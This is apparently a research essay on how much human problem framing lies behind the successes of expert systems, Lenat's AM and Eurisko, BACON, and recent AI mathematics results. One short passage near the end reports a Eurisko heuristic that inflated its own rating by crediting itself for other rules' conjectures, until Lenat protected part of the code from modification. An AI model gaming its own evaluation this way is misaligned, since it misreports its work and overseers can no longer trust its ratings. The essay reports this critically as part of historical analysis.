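PUFF's inference engine came from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. MYCIN's designers had kept its rules separate from the software that applied them, so they could remove the medical rules and reuse the rest. The result, EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"), consisted of the engine and tools for entering rules and explaining conclusions. Removing the rules works as an ablation, although it was not meant as an experiment.

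EMYCIN couldn't diagnose anything without rules about a particular subject. It became PUFF when given 55 rules about lungs, and SACON when given 170 rules about structural engineering. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a complicated simulation program for structures such as aircraft wings and bridges. About 60 rules on blood clotting turned EMYCIN into CLOT, a prototype for diagnosing bleeding disorders. Bennett and Engelmore, who describe SACON and CLOT, found that EMYCIN's medical origins caused problems in only a few places, mainly in the wording of its questions and advice.

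Neither the engine nor the rules can solve anything alone, so splitting the credit between them by percentage would mean very little. The ablation still helps show which part can be reused. The engine carried over from infections to aircraft wings almost unchanged, but people had to write new rules for every domain.

PUFF later went through the opposite ablation, losing the general-purpose engine and keeping the rules. EMYCIN ran on a large research computer at Stanford, which was no use to a hospital laboratory, so the team translated PUFF's rules into ordinary procedures in BASIC. This version went into daily use. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that the program had interpreted over 4,000 cases since 1979 and that physicians accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. The BASIC version had by then grown to 400 rules. This fits Feigenbaum's view that such a program's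 performance comes mostly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the method of inference.

However, an ablation of the finished program doesn't measure how the engine helped people build it. The hospital's physiologists had considered an interpretation program for several years but had struggled to define their criteria as a straightforward algorithm. Once they could write separate if-then rules, a small working system took only a few months to build. EMYCIN's largest contribution may have been a representation in which experts could state what they knew.

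The evaluation of PUFF also shows that its competence came from the expert who supplied its rules. The team adjusted the rules on 107 cases until that expert was satisfied, then froze them and ran 144 new cases. The expert and a physician from another medical centre interpreted the same new cases separately. If diagnoses within one degree of severity count as agreement, PUFF agreed with the expert 96% of the time and with the outside physician 89% of the time, while the two physicians agreed with each other 92% of the time. PUFF was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, and it agreed with the expert more often than the other doctor did.

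When physicians did change a report, they usually just added a sentence comparing the results with those from earlier visits. PUFF could not write such a comparison because its designers had given it no way to represent more than one visit.

### R1 and the cost of a dependable system

R1, later renamed XCON, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers combine parts freely, so somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where the 90 or so components would go. R1 was the fourth attempt to automate this work. Bobrow and colleagues attribute the earlier failures at least partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to see how pieces of knowledge interacted or to add new ones.

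In *The Formative Years*, his account of building R1 at Carnegie-Mellon University, McDermott explains that before the first rule was written, a DEC engineer had broken the task into subtasks and described the actions within each one. McDermott used these descriptions, two manuals and some telephone calls to write a prototype of about 250 rules in roughly three person-months.

McDermott and DEC had also nearly started with the PDP-11 before settling on the VAX-11/780. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how to combine them. McDermott later thought that if they had started with it, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

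The task also needed hardly any search. McDermott had expected R1 to propose arrangements, test them and reject the bad ones. But if the program takes the components in the right order and has enough knowledge at each step, it never has to undo anything. R1 could recognise what to do next at each of about 1,000 steps. People had supplied a description of the problem that, like the colours on the checkerboard, removed most of the difficulty.

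By September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. DEC tested it on 50 recent orders, and six experts who checked the output found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The whole effort had taken less than a person-year. DEC put R1 to work, expecting that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Instead, from May to December 1980, the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of these reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from errors in data people had typed in. Even so, McDermott concluded that R1 had been very inexperienced at the end of the 50-order test, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

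One complaint from a factory was that R1's diagrams were useless for incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. R1 added any missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. R1 was doing the task as specified. The specification was wrong for the people using it, and R1 had no way to discover this. McDermott and two DEC employees fixed the problem in under a person-month by having R1 configure incomplete orders twice, once with the extra parts and once without.

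Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC spent over 50 person-years turning the prototype into XCON, which had about 3,500 rules, configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders and could also handle the PDP-11. They had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. They also explain the purpose of roughly 2,500 of the added rules.

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of the configuration knowledge | somewhat under 40% |
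| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | about 35% |
| A wider task, including cable and floor layout | about 15% |

About half of the new rules, or roughly 1,250, went into doing the original job better, and people added the other half because they had changed the job. By that estimate, the 750-rule version that impressed DEC's experts in 1979 contained less than 40% of the rules it would eventually need for the original job.

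Rule counts are only a rough measure of knowledge. In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language, cutting it from 750 rules to 500 while adding some capabilities. Net growth also leaves out changes to existing rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole 1979 version had. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

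### Counting code in the Dipmeter Advisor

One shortcut is to measure the size of each part of a system. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of how rock layers tilt around an oil well. Smith's *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems* gives the share of the system's code devoted to each function, but Bobrow and colleagues reprint the same figures as shares of memory.

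| Part of the system | Share |
|---|---|
| Interface for the human interpreter | 42% |
| Explicit knowledge, such as the rules | 22% |
| Supporting software | 15% |
| Detection of features in the measurements | 13% |
| Engine that applies the rules | 8% |

The explicit knowledge and the inference engine, which most people would think of as the expert system, make up only 30% of the code in Schlumberger's system. Bobrow and colleagues say this is not unusual, since interfaces took up a third to a half of the code in other systems they knew. Schlumberger had to build a lot of ordinary software around the rules, much as developers now build scaffolds around models.

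The amount of code is a bad guide to where the work went or which part mattered most, as Smith warns. The team studied a single expert for 12 to 18 months, then took about four months to build a prototype with only about 30 rules. The finished knowledge base had 90 rules, so a fifth of the code could hold the results of a long investigation. Feature detection is an even smaller share, but the first prototype could not find two of the tilt patterns or the rock zones that an interpretation depends on. The system couldn't interpret a well without help until the team wrote software to find them.

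It is harder to tell what the large interface shows. After each phase of the analysis, a human interpreter could delete or change the program's conclusions, add new ones or go back to an earlier phase. When the rules supported several interpretations of the same stretch of rock, the person had to choose. Some of the 42% therefore existed because people were still doing part of the task. But much of it displayed the measurements, and Smith points out that this display would help even an interpreter who never used the rules. So even regular use of the Dipmeter Advisor wouldn't prove that its rules were any good.

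### How to pick a problem that will work

Choosing the problem was important enough for practitioners to publish guides to it. Prerau (1985), in *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System*, calls the choice critical and offers a list of desirable attributes, which his team at GTE Laboratories had kept revising while it evaluated possible applications. Slagle and Wick (1988), in *A Method for Evaluating Candidate Expert System Applications*, extended the list and turned it into a scoring method. A team rates a proposed task from 0 to 10 on each of 40 features, gives each feature a weight, and calculates

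score = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight

The team then picks the task with the highest score. If a task rates badly on an important essential feature, Slagle and Wick advise altering it until the rating improves, or discarding it if that fails. Near the end, the team makes slight changes to every remaining candidate to try to raise its score. This procedure is a form of problem framing, and people carry out every step.

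The guides largely agree about what to look for. Bobrow and colleagues recommend tasks that take an expert an hour or two. Simpler technology can probably handle anything that takes a few minutes, and anything longer than a few hours probably requires too much knowledge, unless it consists of a short task repeated many times. Slagle and Wick allow between 15 minutes and 8 hours. Bobrow and colleagues advise against tasks that require common sense, which they call a "tar pit", and against most problems that involve understanding English, complicated spatial models or human intentions.

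Slagle and Wick want a clearly definable task in a stable, self-contained field, with test cases that an expert has already solved. They rule out tasks that require creativity, by which they mean steps that nobody can justify until the solution turns out well. The discovery programs AM and Eurisko were built for this kind of task. Under the guides' criteria, a problem must in effect already come close to meeting Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem, so either someone else has formulated it or formulating it is easy.

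PUFF's task met nearly all of these requirements. Aikins and colleagues say they chose it partly because the field was narrow, the measurements were already in a computer and known to be accurate, and physiologists worded their reports much the same way from case to case. MYCIN's results, by contrast, often suffered because its patients also had related diseases that its knowledge base did not cover.

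This was sensible engineering, but it makes the success rate of expert systems very hard to interpret. Suppose a company considers 100 tasks, builds systems for the ten with the highest scores, and succeeds with nine. Its success rate is 90% on the tasks it picked. Across all 100, the rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the others would have failed, to 99%, if they would all have worked. The guides predict that the low-scoring tasks would mostly have failed. That is plausible, but checking it would have required building systems for a sample of them. The predictions could be too pessimistic, since the PDP-11 would have been a terrible first choice for R1, yet XCON handled it after several more years of work.

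Selection can also hide a weakness in a program that seems to succeed at its task. The expert behind the Dipmeter Advisor provided both its rules and the examples for testing them. On familiar examples, he seemed to reason with if-then rules. Smith and his colleagues later tried examples from around the world on a number of interpreters, and all of them reasoned differently about completely unfamiliar wells, relying on their understanding of the geology and geometry. The Dipmeter Advisor had no model of the geological processes behind its rules, just as MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms. Such programs copied what experts do with familiar cases, and test cases chosen by the same expert were unlikely to reveal that the programs lacked the understanding experts use on unfamiliar ones.

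Sometimes removing a problem was better than building an expert system to solve it. Technicians at Xerox were spending 30 to 50% of their group's resources on one computer disk unit, so a team began building an expert system called DARN to help them diagnose its faults. After three months of work, the project paused for another three. During the pause, Xerox phased out the disk and its controller in favour of a unit with a single circuit board that technicians could swap, which made DARN's knowledge obsolete. Even if DARN had become excellent at diagnosing the old disk, it might never have produced a recommendation to replace it.

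### Labour per new domain

The amount of human work needed to make the same kind of system competent in a new domain is a more informative measure than the success rate, because it reflects the human framing that a success rate leaves out. The surviving records allow some rough estimates of this work. Where the sources don't give hours, these estimates assume a 40-hour week and an 1,800-hour year.

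| System | Recorded human work | Rules | Hours per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOT | about 60 person-hours | about 60 | about 1 |
| PUFF in 1977 | under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering | 55 | up to about 15 |
| SACON | about 4 person-months | 170 | about 4 |
| R1 in 1979 | under 1 person-year | 750 | up to 2.4 |
| XCON, additions by 1986 | over 50 person-years | about 2,500 | over 30 |

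These figures don't measure the same thing. CLOT took three days because its expertise came from a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had refined it. PUFF's figure covers the work needed to reach good agreement with its expert on 150 new cases. XCON's includes writing rules, collecting data, speeding up the software and making years of corrections. The estimate for SACON leaves out meetings and problem formulation. Even so, a demonstration in a new domain could take less than two working weeks of one person's time, while DEC's dependable product took more than 90,000 hours. Anyone who judged the technology by its prototypes would have badly underestimated the human contribution.

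For a fair measure, someone other than the builders should choose the domains and test cases. The count should run from the first discussion of the task until the system reaches a stated standard, and it should include failures, as hours per success does. Yearly upkeep should be reported separately, because leaving it out would make XCON appear to need much less work. No one seems to have measured any expert system this way, and builders picked all the domains in the table.

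Even a fair version of the measure would need careful interpretation. SACON took about four hours per rule and CLOT about one. Bennett and Engelmore attribute part of the drop to better tools, which let people type rules in shorthand, set up data structures automatically and warned when a new rule overlapped with an old one. CLOT also had a smaller task and a lower standard to meet. It had become easier to enter knowledge into EMYCIN, but EMYCIN was no better at deciding what knowledge a problem needed. For forecasting, a fall in labour therefore matters most when it includes the hours people spend formulating the problem.

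### Why most of the systems fell out of use

Half of XCON's rules changed every year, but hand-entered knowledge did not doom every expert system. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications to track down a subset of the systems by telephone and collected details on each. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third continued to thrive.

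Gill found that the most important causes of these short lives appeared to be managerial, and that they were mostly not due to technical or economic failure. Users didn't accept the systems, companies couldn't keep the developers or struggled to move from development to maintenance, and priorities changed. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC almost cancelled XCON three times because the words "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes.

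This is good evidence against the simple explanation that the programs didn't work. It is weaker evidence that hand-entered knowledge was harmless, because two of Gill's managerial causes are closely connected to it. When a system's competence depends on people revising its rules every year, losing the developers who understand those rules is both a technical and a staffing problem. The need for maintenance can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary business software needs it too, and a third of the systems survived even though they also relied on hand-entered knowledge. A company with a stable task and a committed maintenance team could apparently keep a hand-built system going for years.

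Gill's sample also includes only systems that somebody had thought worth building and that had reached a catalogue of commercial applications, so probably few of them had failed technically. His survey omits the tasks that companies rejected at the start or gave up on halfway through the interviews, where the limits of hand-entered knowledge would have been easiest to see.

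## AM and Eurisko: discovery programs and their representations

People chose the tasks for expert systems and did much of the work of formulating them, but two programs by Douglas Lenat seemed to formulate their own. AM, which he built for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, defined new mathematical concepts, looked for patterns in them and picked its own next task, without being given a problem to solve. Its successor, Eurisko, also invented some of its own rules, and its fleets won a national war-game tournament twice. If these programs did formulate their own problems, computers were already doing part of the framing fifty years ago.

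### How AM picked its next task

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary mathematics, such as sets, lists, equality and the composition of two operations. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, describes each concept as a record with 25 slots for things like its definition, examples, generalizations and a numerical rating of its worth. Most of the slots were empty at first. AM only filled in slots, but this often produced new concepts with empty slots of their own.

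AM kept a list of possible tasks, called the agenda. Each task, such as "fill in examples of primes", had a list of reasons for doing it, which determined its rating. AM took the task with the highest rating, collected the rules that applied to it and ran them until they finished or used up their time. Then it went back to the agenda. AM had about 240 rules, which Lenat called heuristics. If AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added "generalize this concept" to the agenda. If some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of a second, another heuristic created a new concept for the overlap.

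In one run, for example, AM had just defined the divisors of a number when a rule for examining extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor. Of the numbers it tried, 24 had two divisors and 11 had three. All 11 were perfect squares (49, for instance, has the divisors 1, 7 and 49). AM took their square roots, found that these seemed always to have exactly two divisors, and raised its ratings of the concepts involved. The person watching then typed an instruction to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

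The task ratings mattered. Miller (1982), in *Analogy and Mathematical Reasoning*, reports that when Lenat made AM choose at random among its top twenty tasks, it made interesting discoveries about three times more slowly. When it chose at random from the whole agenda, its search lost direction. But Lenat had written the rules that decided what was interesting and set the values used in the ratings. By Miller's count, about a quarter of the heuristics mainly directed AM's attention.

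In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 concepts, about half of them well known in mathematics. It arrived at natural numbers, simple arithmetic and primes. AM could not prove anything, but it conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization. It also conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Miller reports an objection by the AI researcher Alan Bundy that the examples in the thesis give only a trivial version, in which an even number is the sum of any number of primes, so adding up enough 2s always works. Miller thought AM could easily have reached the real conjecture in the same way.

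### From bags to numbers

The step from sets to numbers is AM's most impressive result and the one where the human contribution is easiest to find. AM tested random pairs of objects for equality and found very few equal pairs, so it weakened the definition of equality. One of the weaker versions amounted to "has the same length as". An operation called CANONIZE then searched for a way to convert objects so that any two of the same length would become equal. The conversion it found replaced every element with the symbol T, so the lists (A B C) and (D E F) both became (T T T), which can stand for the number three.

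Kenneth Haase of MIT, who later rebuilt Eurisko as a program called Cyrano, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM used CANONIZE only once, to arrive at numbers. The operation could recognise only a handful of ways to group lists, and it couldn't do anything further with the numbers it had just produced. Lenat wrote that he had not considered it fair to include guidance that could help in only one situation. He may well have intended CANONIZE to be general, but in practice it was that kind of guidance.

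AM called its new concept "Bags-of-Ts", and Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Haase argues that Lenat also supplied the connection between a row of Ts and the class of all collections of that size. Readers who see the word "Numbers" in a printout associate it with what they learned about numbers in school, most of which was not in the program.

The starting concepts helped too. One was the bag, a collection in which the same item can appear more than once. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the successor program, Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance because bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. Miller points out that equality was just as important to the discovery of numbers, and that AM never rediscovered it when it was not among the starting concepts.

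### Why small changes to Lisp produced mathematics

Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, and each concept's definition was a short Lisp program that checked whether something was an example of the concept. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that an object was a set and that all its elements were sets. To generalize the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code. It then treated the new code as the definition of a new concept, which was very often meaningful, and looked for examples.

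Lenat took several years to see why. In the Eurisko paper, he writes that AM was really exploring the space of small Lisp programs. Lisp has mathematical roots, and many useful mathematical functions take only a line or two to write in it, so a program that changes short pieces of Lisp will often find them. He says this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, withheld the colours from the mutilated checkerboard, but his language gave AM a representation that already suited its subject.

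This also explains why AM stalled. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing that much code more or less blindly rarely produces anything useful. Lenat had first thought that AM stalled because it could invent concepts but not heuristics, so its old rules fitted its new concepts less and less well. He therefore designed Eurisko to treat heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could modify. For a long time the results were terrible. Many heuristics had a condition or an action more than a page long, and changing them nearly always made them useless or worse.

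Lenat's solution was to break each heuristic into many small slots, such as one for actions that print something at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same methods of modifying code began to produce useful heuristics. This is the best evidence for his diagnosis because it is close to an ablation in which only the representation changes. However, the change took about six years, he altered much else in that time, and he gives no success rates for before and after.

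Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown made this the main argument of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They say that representation has a crucial and unique role in forming theories, and they ask where the meaning of a discovered concept "really resides". If much of that meaning resides in Lisp and in the person reading the output, AM contributed much less to its discoveries than the list of rediscoveries suggests.

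Haase thought this was correct but incomplete. In his earlier paper, also called *Discovery Systems* (1986), he points out that multiplication was only one step of code modification away from AM's starting concepts, and the divisors of a number were only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would have found both eventually. He argues that AM deserves credit for turning its findings into new concepts and building on them, which is how defining primes led it to conjectures about primes. AM stalled when it produced concepts, such as the bags of Ts, that its own methods could no longer use.

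Miller had another explanation for the stall: AM had no goals. Mathematicians usually come up with new concepts while trying to solve a particular problem, but AM explored without one. I think this weakness adds to the other explanations more than it competes with them. It bears directly on problem formulation because, although AM chose tasks, it never had a problem whose solution would have shown that a concept was worth having.

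### What Ritchie and Hanna could not find in the thesis

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM produced its results, and they call its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their paper *AM* (1984) uses the program as an example of a wider problem in AI, where researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them.

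Miller describes the first exchange in the argument, which had begun by 1981. Hanna and Ritchie suspected that Lenat had designed the starting concepts and rules to produce the discoveries he reported. Lenat replied that he had designed almost all of them before writing the program and changed virtually none afterwards. He added that AM had missed some discoveries he expected and made others that surprised him. Miller accepted this answer.

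Miller was less satisfied on the critics' other main point, that the program described in the thesis could not be the one that produced the results. AM found that the union of two sets is often equal to one of them, which led it to the concept of a superset. Miller could not find a rule in the thesis that would have led AM to this finding. Lenat seemed to concede that he had coded some of the listed rules together, but he insisted that the control mechanism was just as he had described it, and Miller thought these two statements were incompatible.

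This matters for assigning credit because nobody can remove a rule and measure the effect without knowing which rules the program contains. In 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. That is a bit harsh, since Lenat and Haase had both investigated what went wrong, which Haase considered unusual in AI. But apparently nobody tried the most obvious experiment of giving AM the same concepts in a less convenient language than Lisp.

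### Eurisko designs a fleet

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules cover the costs and trade-offs. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

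Lenat did a lot of framing before Eurisko started. He chose the game partly because most battles were tactically trivial, so fleet design decided who won. He added 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, to describe the weapons, the types of damage and the rest of the rules. He also added three heuristics for running simulated battles and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko could work on several topics, and Lenat selected "Games".

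Eurisko then changed the fleet and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It compared the winning and losing designs and proposed several general rules that would explain the result. It checked these against earlier battles, and if more than one survived, it designed new fleets to test the rules against each other. The surviving rules guided later changes. The first changes were random, but Eurisko soon learned, for example, that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour were all better.

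Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical first exchange, the opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5. After two rounds, Eurisko had 70 ships left and the opponent had 11. After four, Eurisko had 46 and the opponent had 1.

Some of the designs exploited loopholes. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. It also found by accident that a tiny, very agile ship was practically impossible to hit, when a losing fleet's last ship, a lifeboat, survived round after round. Lenat admits that little of this would apply to real naval design.

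Still, these designs were a real contribution by the program. The game's designers had built their own mathematical model and concluded from it that about twenty huge ships would be best. Lenat's starting fleet and most of the other entries were close to this. Eurisko's final designs were very different from anything people had given it. After the organisers changed the rules for 1982, many of its designs were illegal or useless, but most of its general rules still held. One of these was to choose a nearly extreme solution, and it helped Eurisko find a new fleet of fast ships with no armour.

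Eurisko also proposed adding a quick preliminary check to speed up a standard function in Lisp, the language it was written in. To Lenat's surprise, this worked, because his machine's version of Lisp had a bug that made the function unnecessarily slow.

### The 60/40 credit

Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets. Lenat let it run overnight, sometimes on several machines, and reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, or roughly 100 times in all. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He therefore concludes that the credit for the win should be split "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, though neither could have won alone.

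The percentage is not a measurement, and Lenat doesn't explain how he arrived at it or whether his 60% covers only the reviews or also the 146 concepts and the starting fleet. He says Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them, so 40% seems low for its share of the designing. But 40% is far too high for its share of the framing, since Eurisko had no part in choosing the tournament or encoding its rules.

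Lenat's remark that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone is more useful, because it describes an interaction that somebody could have tested. There is some evidence that Lenat could not have won alone, as his own starting fleet resembled the fleets that Eurisko beat. However, the runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, so another entrant came close to the winning design, presumably without a discovery program.

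The other half of the remark depends on what "alone" means. Eurisko could not have started without the encoded rules of the game. It might still have won without Lenat's reviews, since he says that the errors he caught would have wasted a great deal of time before Eurisko corrected them, so more computing might have replaced much of his culling. He reports no run without the reviews and none in which a simpler search program used the same battle simulator, so we cannot tell how much either Lenat's judgment or Eurisko's heuristics added.

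Eurisko recorded the creator of each concept in a slot. According to the journalist George Johnson, these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but more and more of the later ones named a heuristic. The percentage of concepts credited to heuristics would be misleading, though, because Eurisko created over a hundred concepts just by making a "FocusOn" task for each concept that Lenat had entered.

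Two time stamps suggest that Lenat took days, not months, to enter the concepts. He created the concept for one weapon at 4:19 p.m. on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament, by editing the record for another. He created a companion concept 14 minutes later. At that pace, all 146 concepts would have taken him about 33 hours. Two time stamps are very weak evidence, and the estimate leaves out the time he spent reading the rules and reviewing the runs.

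### BACON and the choice of variables

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for scientific laws in tables of numbers. Its basic rules were to report a law if a quantity was constant, to consider the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and to consider their product if one rose as the other fell.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). With modern figures, in units of the Earth's distance and the Earth's year, the search goes like this:

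| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so in its third step BACON multiplies those two and finds the law that D³/P² is constant.

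David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticized this kind of result in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that the hard part of Kepler's work was deciding which quantities mattered, when he was also considering musical harmonies and the regular solids. BACON's builders gave it only two columns of relevant numbers. Chalmers and his co-authors also cited a study by Qin and Simon in which university students, given the same kind of data, could find the law within about an hour. In their view, a program that receives a finished representation skips the part of thinking that most needs explaining.

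This is a strong objection to crediting BACON with Kepler's discovery, but it applies less to later versions, which could introduce quantities that were not in the data. Given the currents produced by different combinations of batteries and wires, BACON could assign each wire a number that worked as its conductance. People had still chosen the experiments and decided to measure current.

The best-known reply was *Analogy Just Looks Like High-Level Perception* (1998), in which Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues mostly defended their own program, SME. SME finds analogies by matching two descriptions, such as one of the solar system and one of an atom. Chalmers and his co-authors had said that the people who wrote SME's descriptions had already done the interesting work. Forbus and his colleagues answered that building descriptions and comparing them are separate processes, which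 researchers can study separately and which can alternate in a larger system. They also objected that Copycat, the rival program from Hofstadter's group, worked only on strings of letters, in a small world its own designers had set up.

Both sides have a point, because they were largely arguing about different things. Forbus and his colleagues are right that a program can be a good model of one stage of thought even if people supply the input, but it shouldn't get credit for the other stages. If Copycat's designers also chose its vocabulary, that shows how hard it is to avoid human framing, but it hardly weakens the case against BACON.

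### The recovered source code

For decades nobody could check the disputed claims about AM and Eurisko, because Lenat said he had kept no copies of either program. In November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for file names Lenat had mentioned in his thesis and found both programs in an online archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version of *EURISKO* that runs, reportedly with almost no changes, on a revival of Lenat's Lisp system.

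So far this has not changed the account of who contributed what. It shows that Eurisko was a real program that can still run, which some people had doubted, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of the code that settles the old arguments. The AM files may also differ from the 1976 program. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White-flame warns that one of the main files is much newer than the others, and that Lenat had split another since writing the thesis. Stanford's library also has a December 1975 printout, catalogued as *AM coding in Interlisp*, which could help in comparing the versions.

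The code makes some of the missing experiments possible. Researchers could look for the rule that detected supersets, or run AM without CANONIZE. If the Eurisko files preserve enough creator slots and time stamps, they could also give a much better estimate of Lenat's hours than two entries from a published paper.

### Judging a claim of autonomous discovery

Eurisko's fleets are better evidence of machine discovery than AM's primes, even though AM was the more autonomous program if we count only human interventions. AM ran with almost none apart from the renaming of concepts, while Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work about 100 times. But AM's first definition of multiplication was one step from its starting point, and BACON reached Kepler's law in three steps. Eurisko's ships had about 50 parameters with around 10 possible values each, which allows about 10^50 designs for a single ship, and the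 good designs did not resemble the one it started from.

A claim of autonomous discovery should therefore come with an estimate of how far the result was from what people supplied. The most direct way to estimate this is to run a blind search with the same representation and test of success. If the blind search finds the result in reasonable time, most of the credit belongs to whoever set up the search. Lenat made a comparison like this in another of Eurisko's domains, a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutations made almost no progress, while mutations guided by heuristics progressed quickly. This supports his view that the heuristics contributed to Eurisko's results, but he reports no such test for the fleets.

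As with expert systems, the human work needed for each new domain is better evidence of how much a program depends on human framing than its best result in any one domain. When Lenat gave AM some concepts from geometry, Miller found that it spent much of its time restating its number theory in terms of angles. Eurisko worked on mathematics for about 500 hours without finding any powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. In chip design, it began with electric charges moving through materials, until the Stanford engineer James Gibbons decided that this level was too low and the team switched to paths of conduction. Eurisko went on to find useful devices after this human change to its representation.

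A program's claims also need an outside check. One of Eurisko's heuristics reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat was excited until he worked out that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. He eventually had to protect part of the code so that Eurisko couldn't modify it.

Rediscoveries are weak evidence even with an honest judge, because a mature field has already developed a good representation, and the builders will probably start the program with it. New results are better evidence, but they also depend on the world people have built for the program. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) imagines a program that learns physics by experimenting in a simulator based on Newton's laws. It might rediscover Newton's mechanics or find an equivalent formulation, but it could never discover relativity, because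 the simulator would have no relativistic effects.

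## Choosing and stating the task for current models

Lenat chose a war game that suited Eurisko, and companies chose tasks that suited expert systems. People still choose most of the problems that current models work on, although the models need much less help once they have a problem. This choice is easiest to see in mathematics, because many open problems are on public lists and computers can check many of the answers.

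### Why a list of solved problems needs a denominator

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had found new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes all ten problems as of substantial interest to specialists. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much money on without finding a solution.

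The success rate depends on how many problems OpenAI attempted, which the list of ten results doesn't show. If it tried only these ten, someone with another problem of the same kind can reasonably expect a solution, but if it tried 500, the chance is about 2%. A social media user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, but nobody has confirmed it.

Published papers have the same problem, since few people write one about a model that made no progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates open problems that mathematicians say they settled with AI, and treats the table as evidence about the kinds of claim people make, not as a count of problems solved. Many of the entries come from one well-known collection, the problems posed by Paul Erdős. That may partly reflect what AI is good at, but it also reflects where people looked for problems to give it.

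One remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance. The research group Epoch AI keeps a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians picked and graded by importance, and its *About FrontierMath* presents the set as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. Even with a fixed list, it can be unclear whether to credit a solution to a human or an AI. Until September 2026, Epoch counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and credited all other solutions to humans. People then solved several problems by closely directing an AI, and probably would not have solved them without it. Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for these solutions and suggests counting them as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories, so work that the old rule credited entirely to humans would be credited entirely to AI.

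### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left over a thousand problems scattered through his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom's website collects them and marks each one as open or solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

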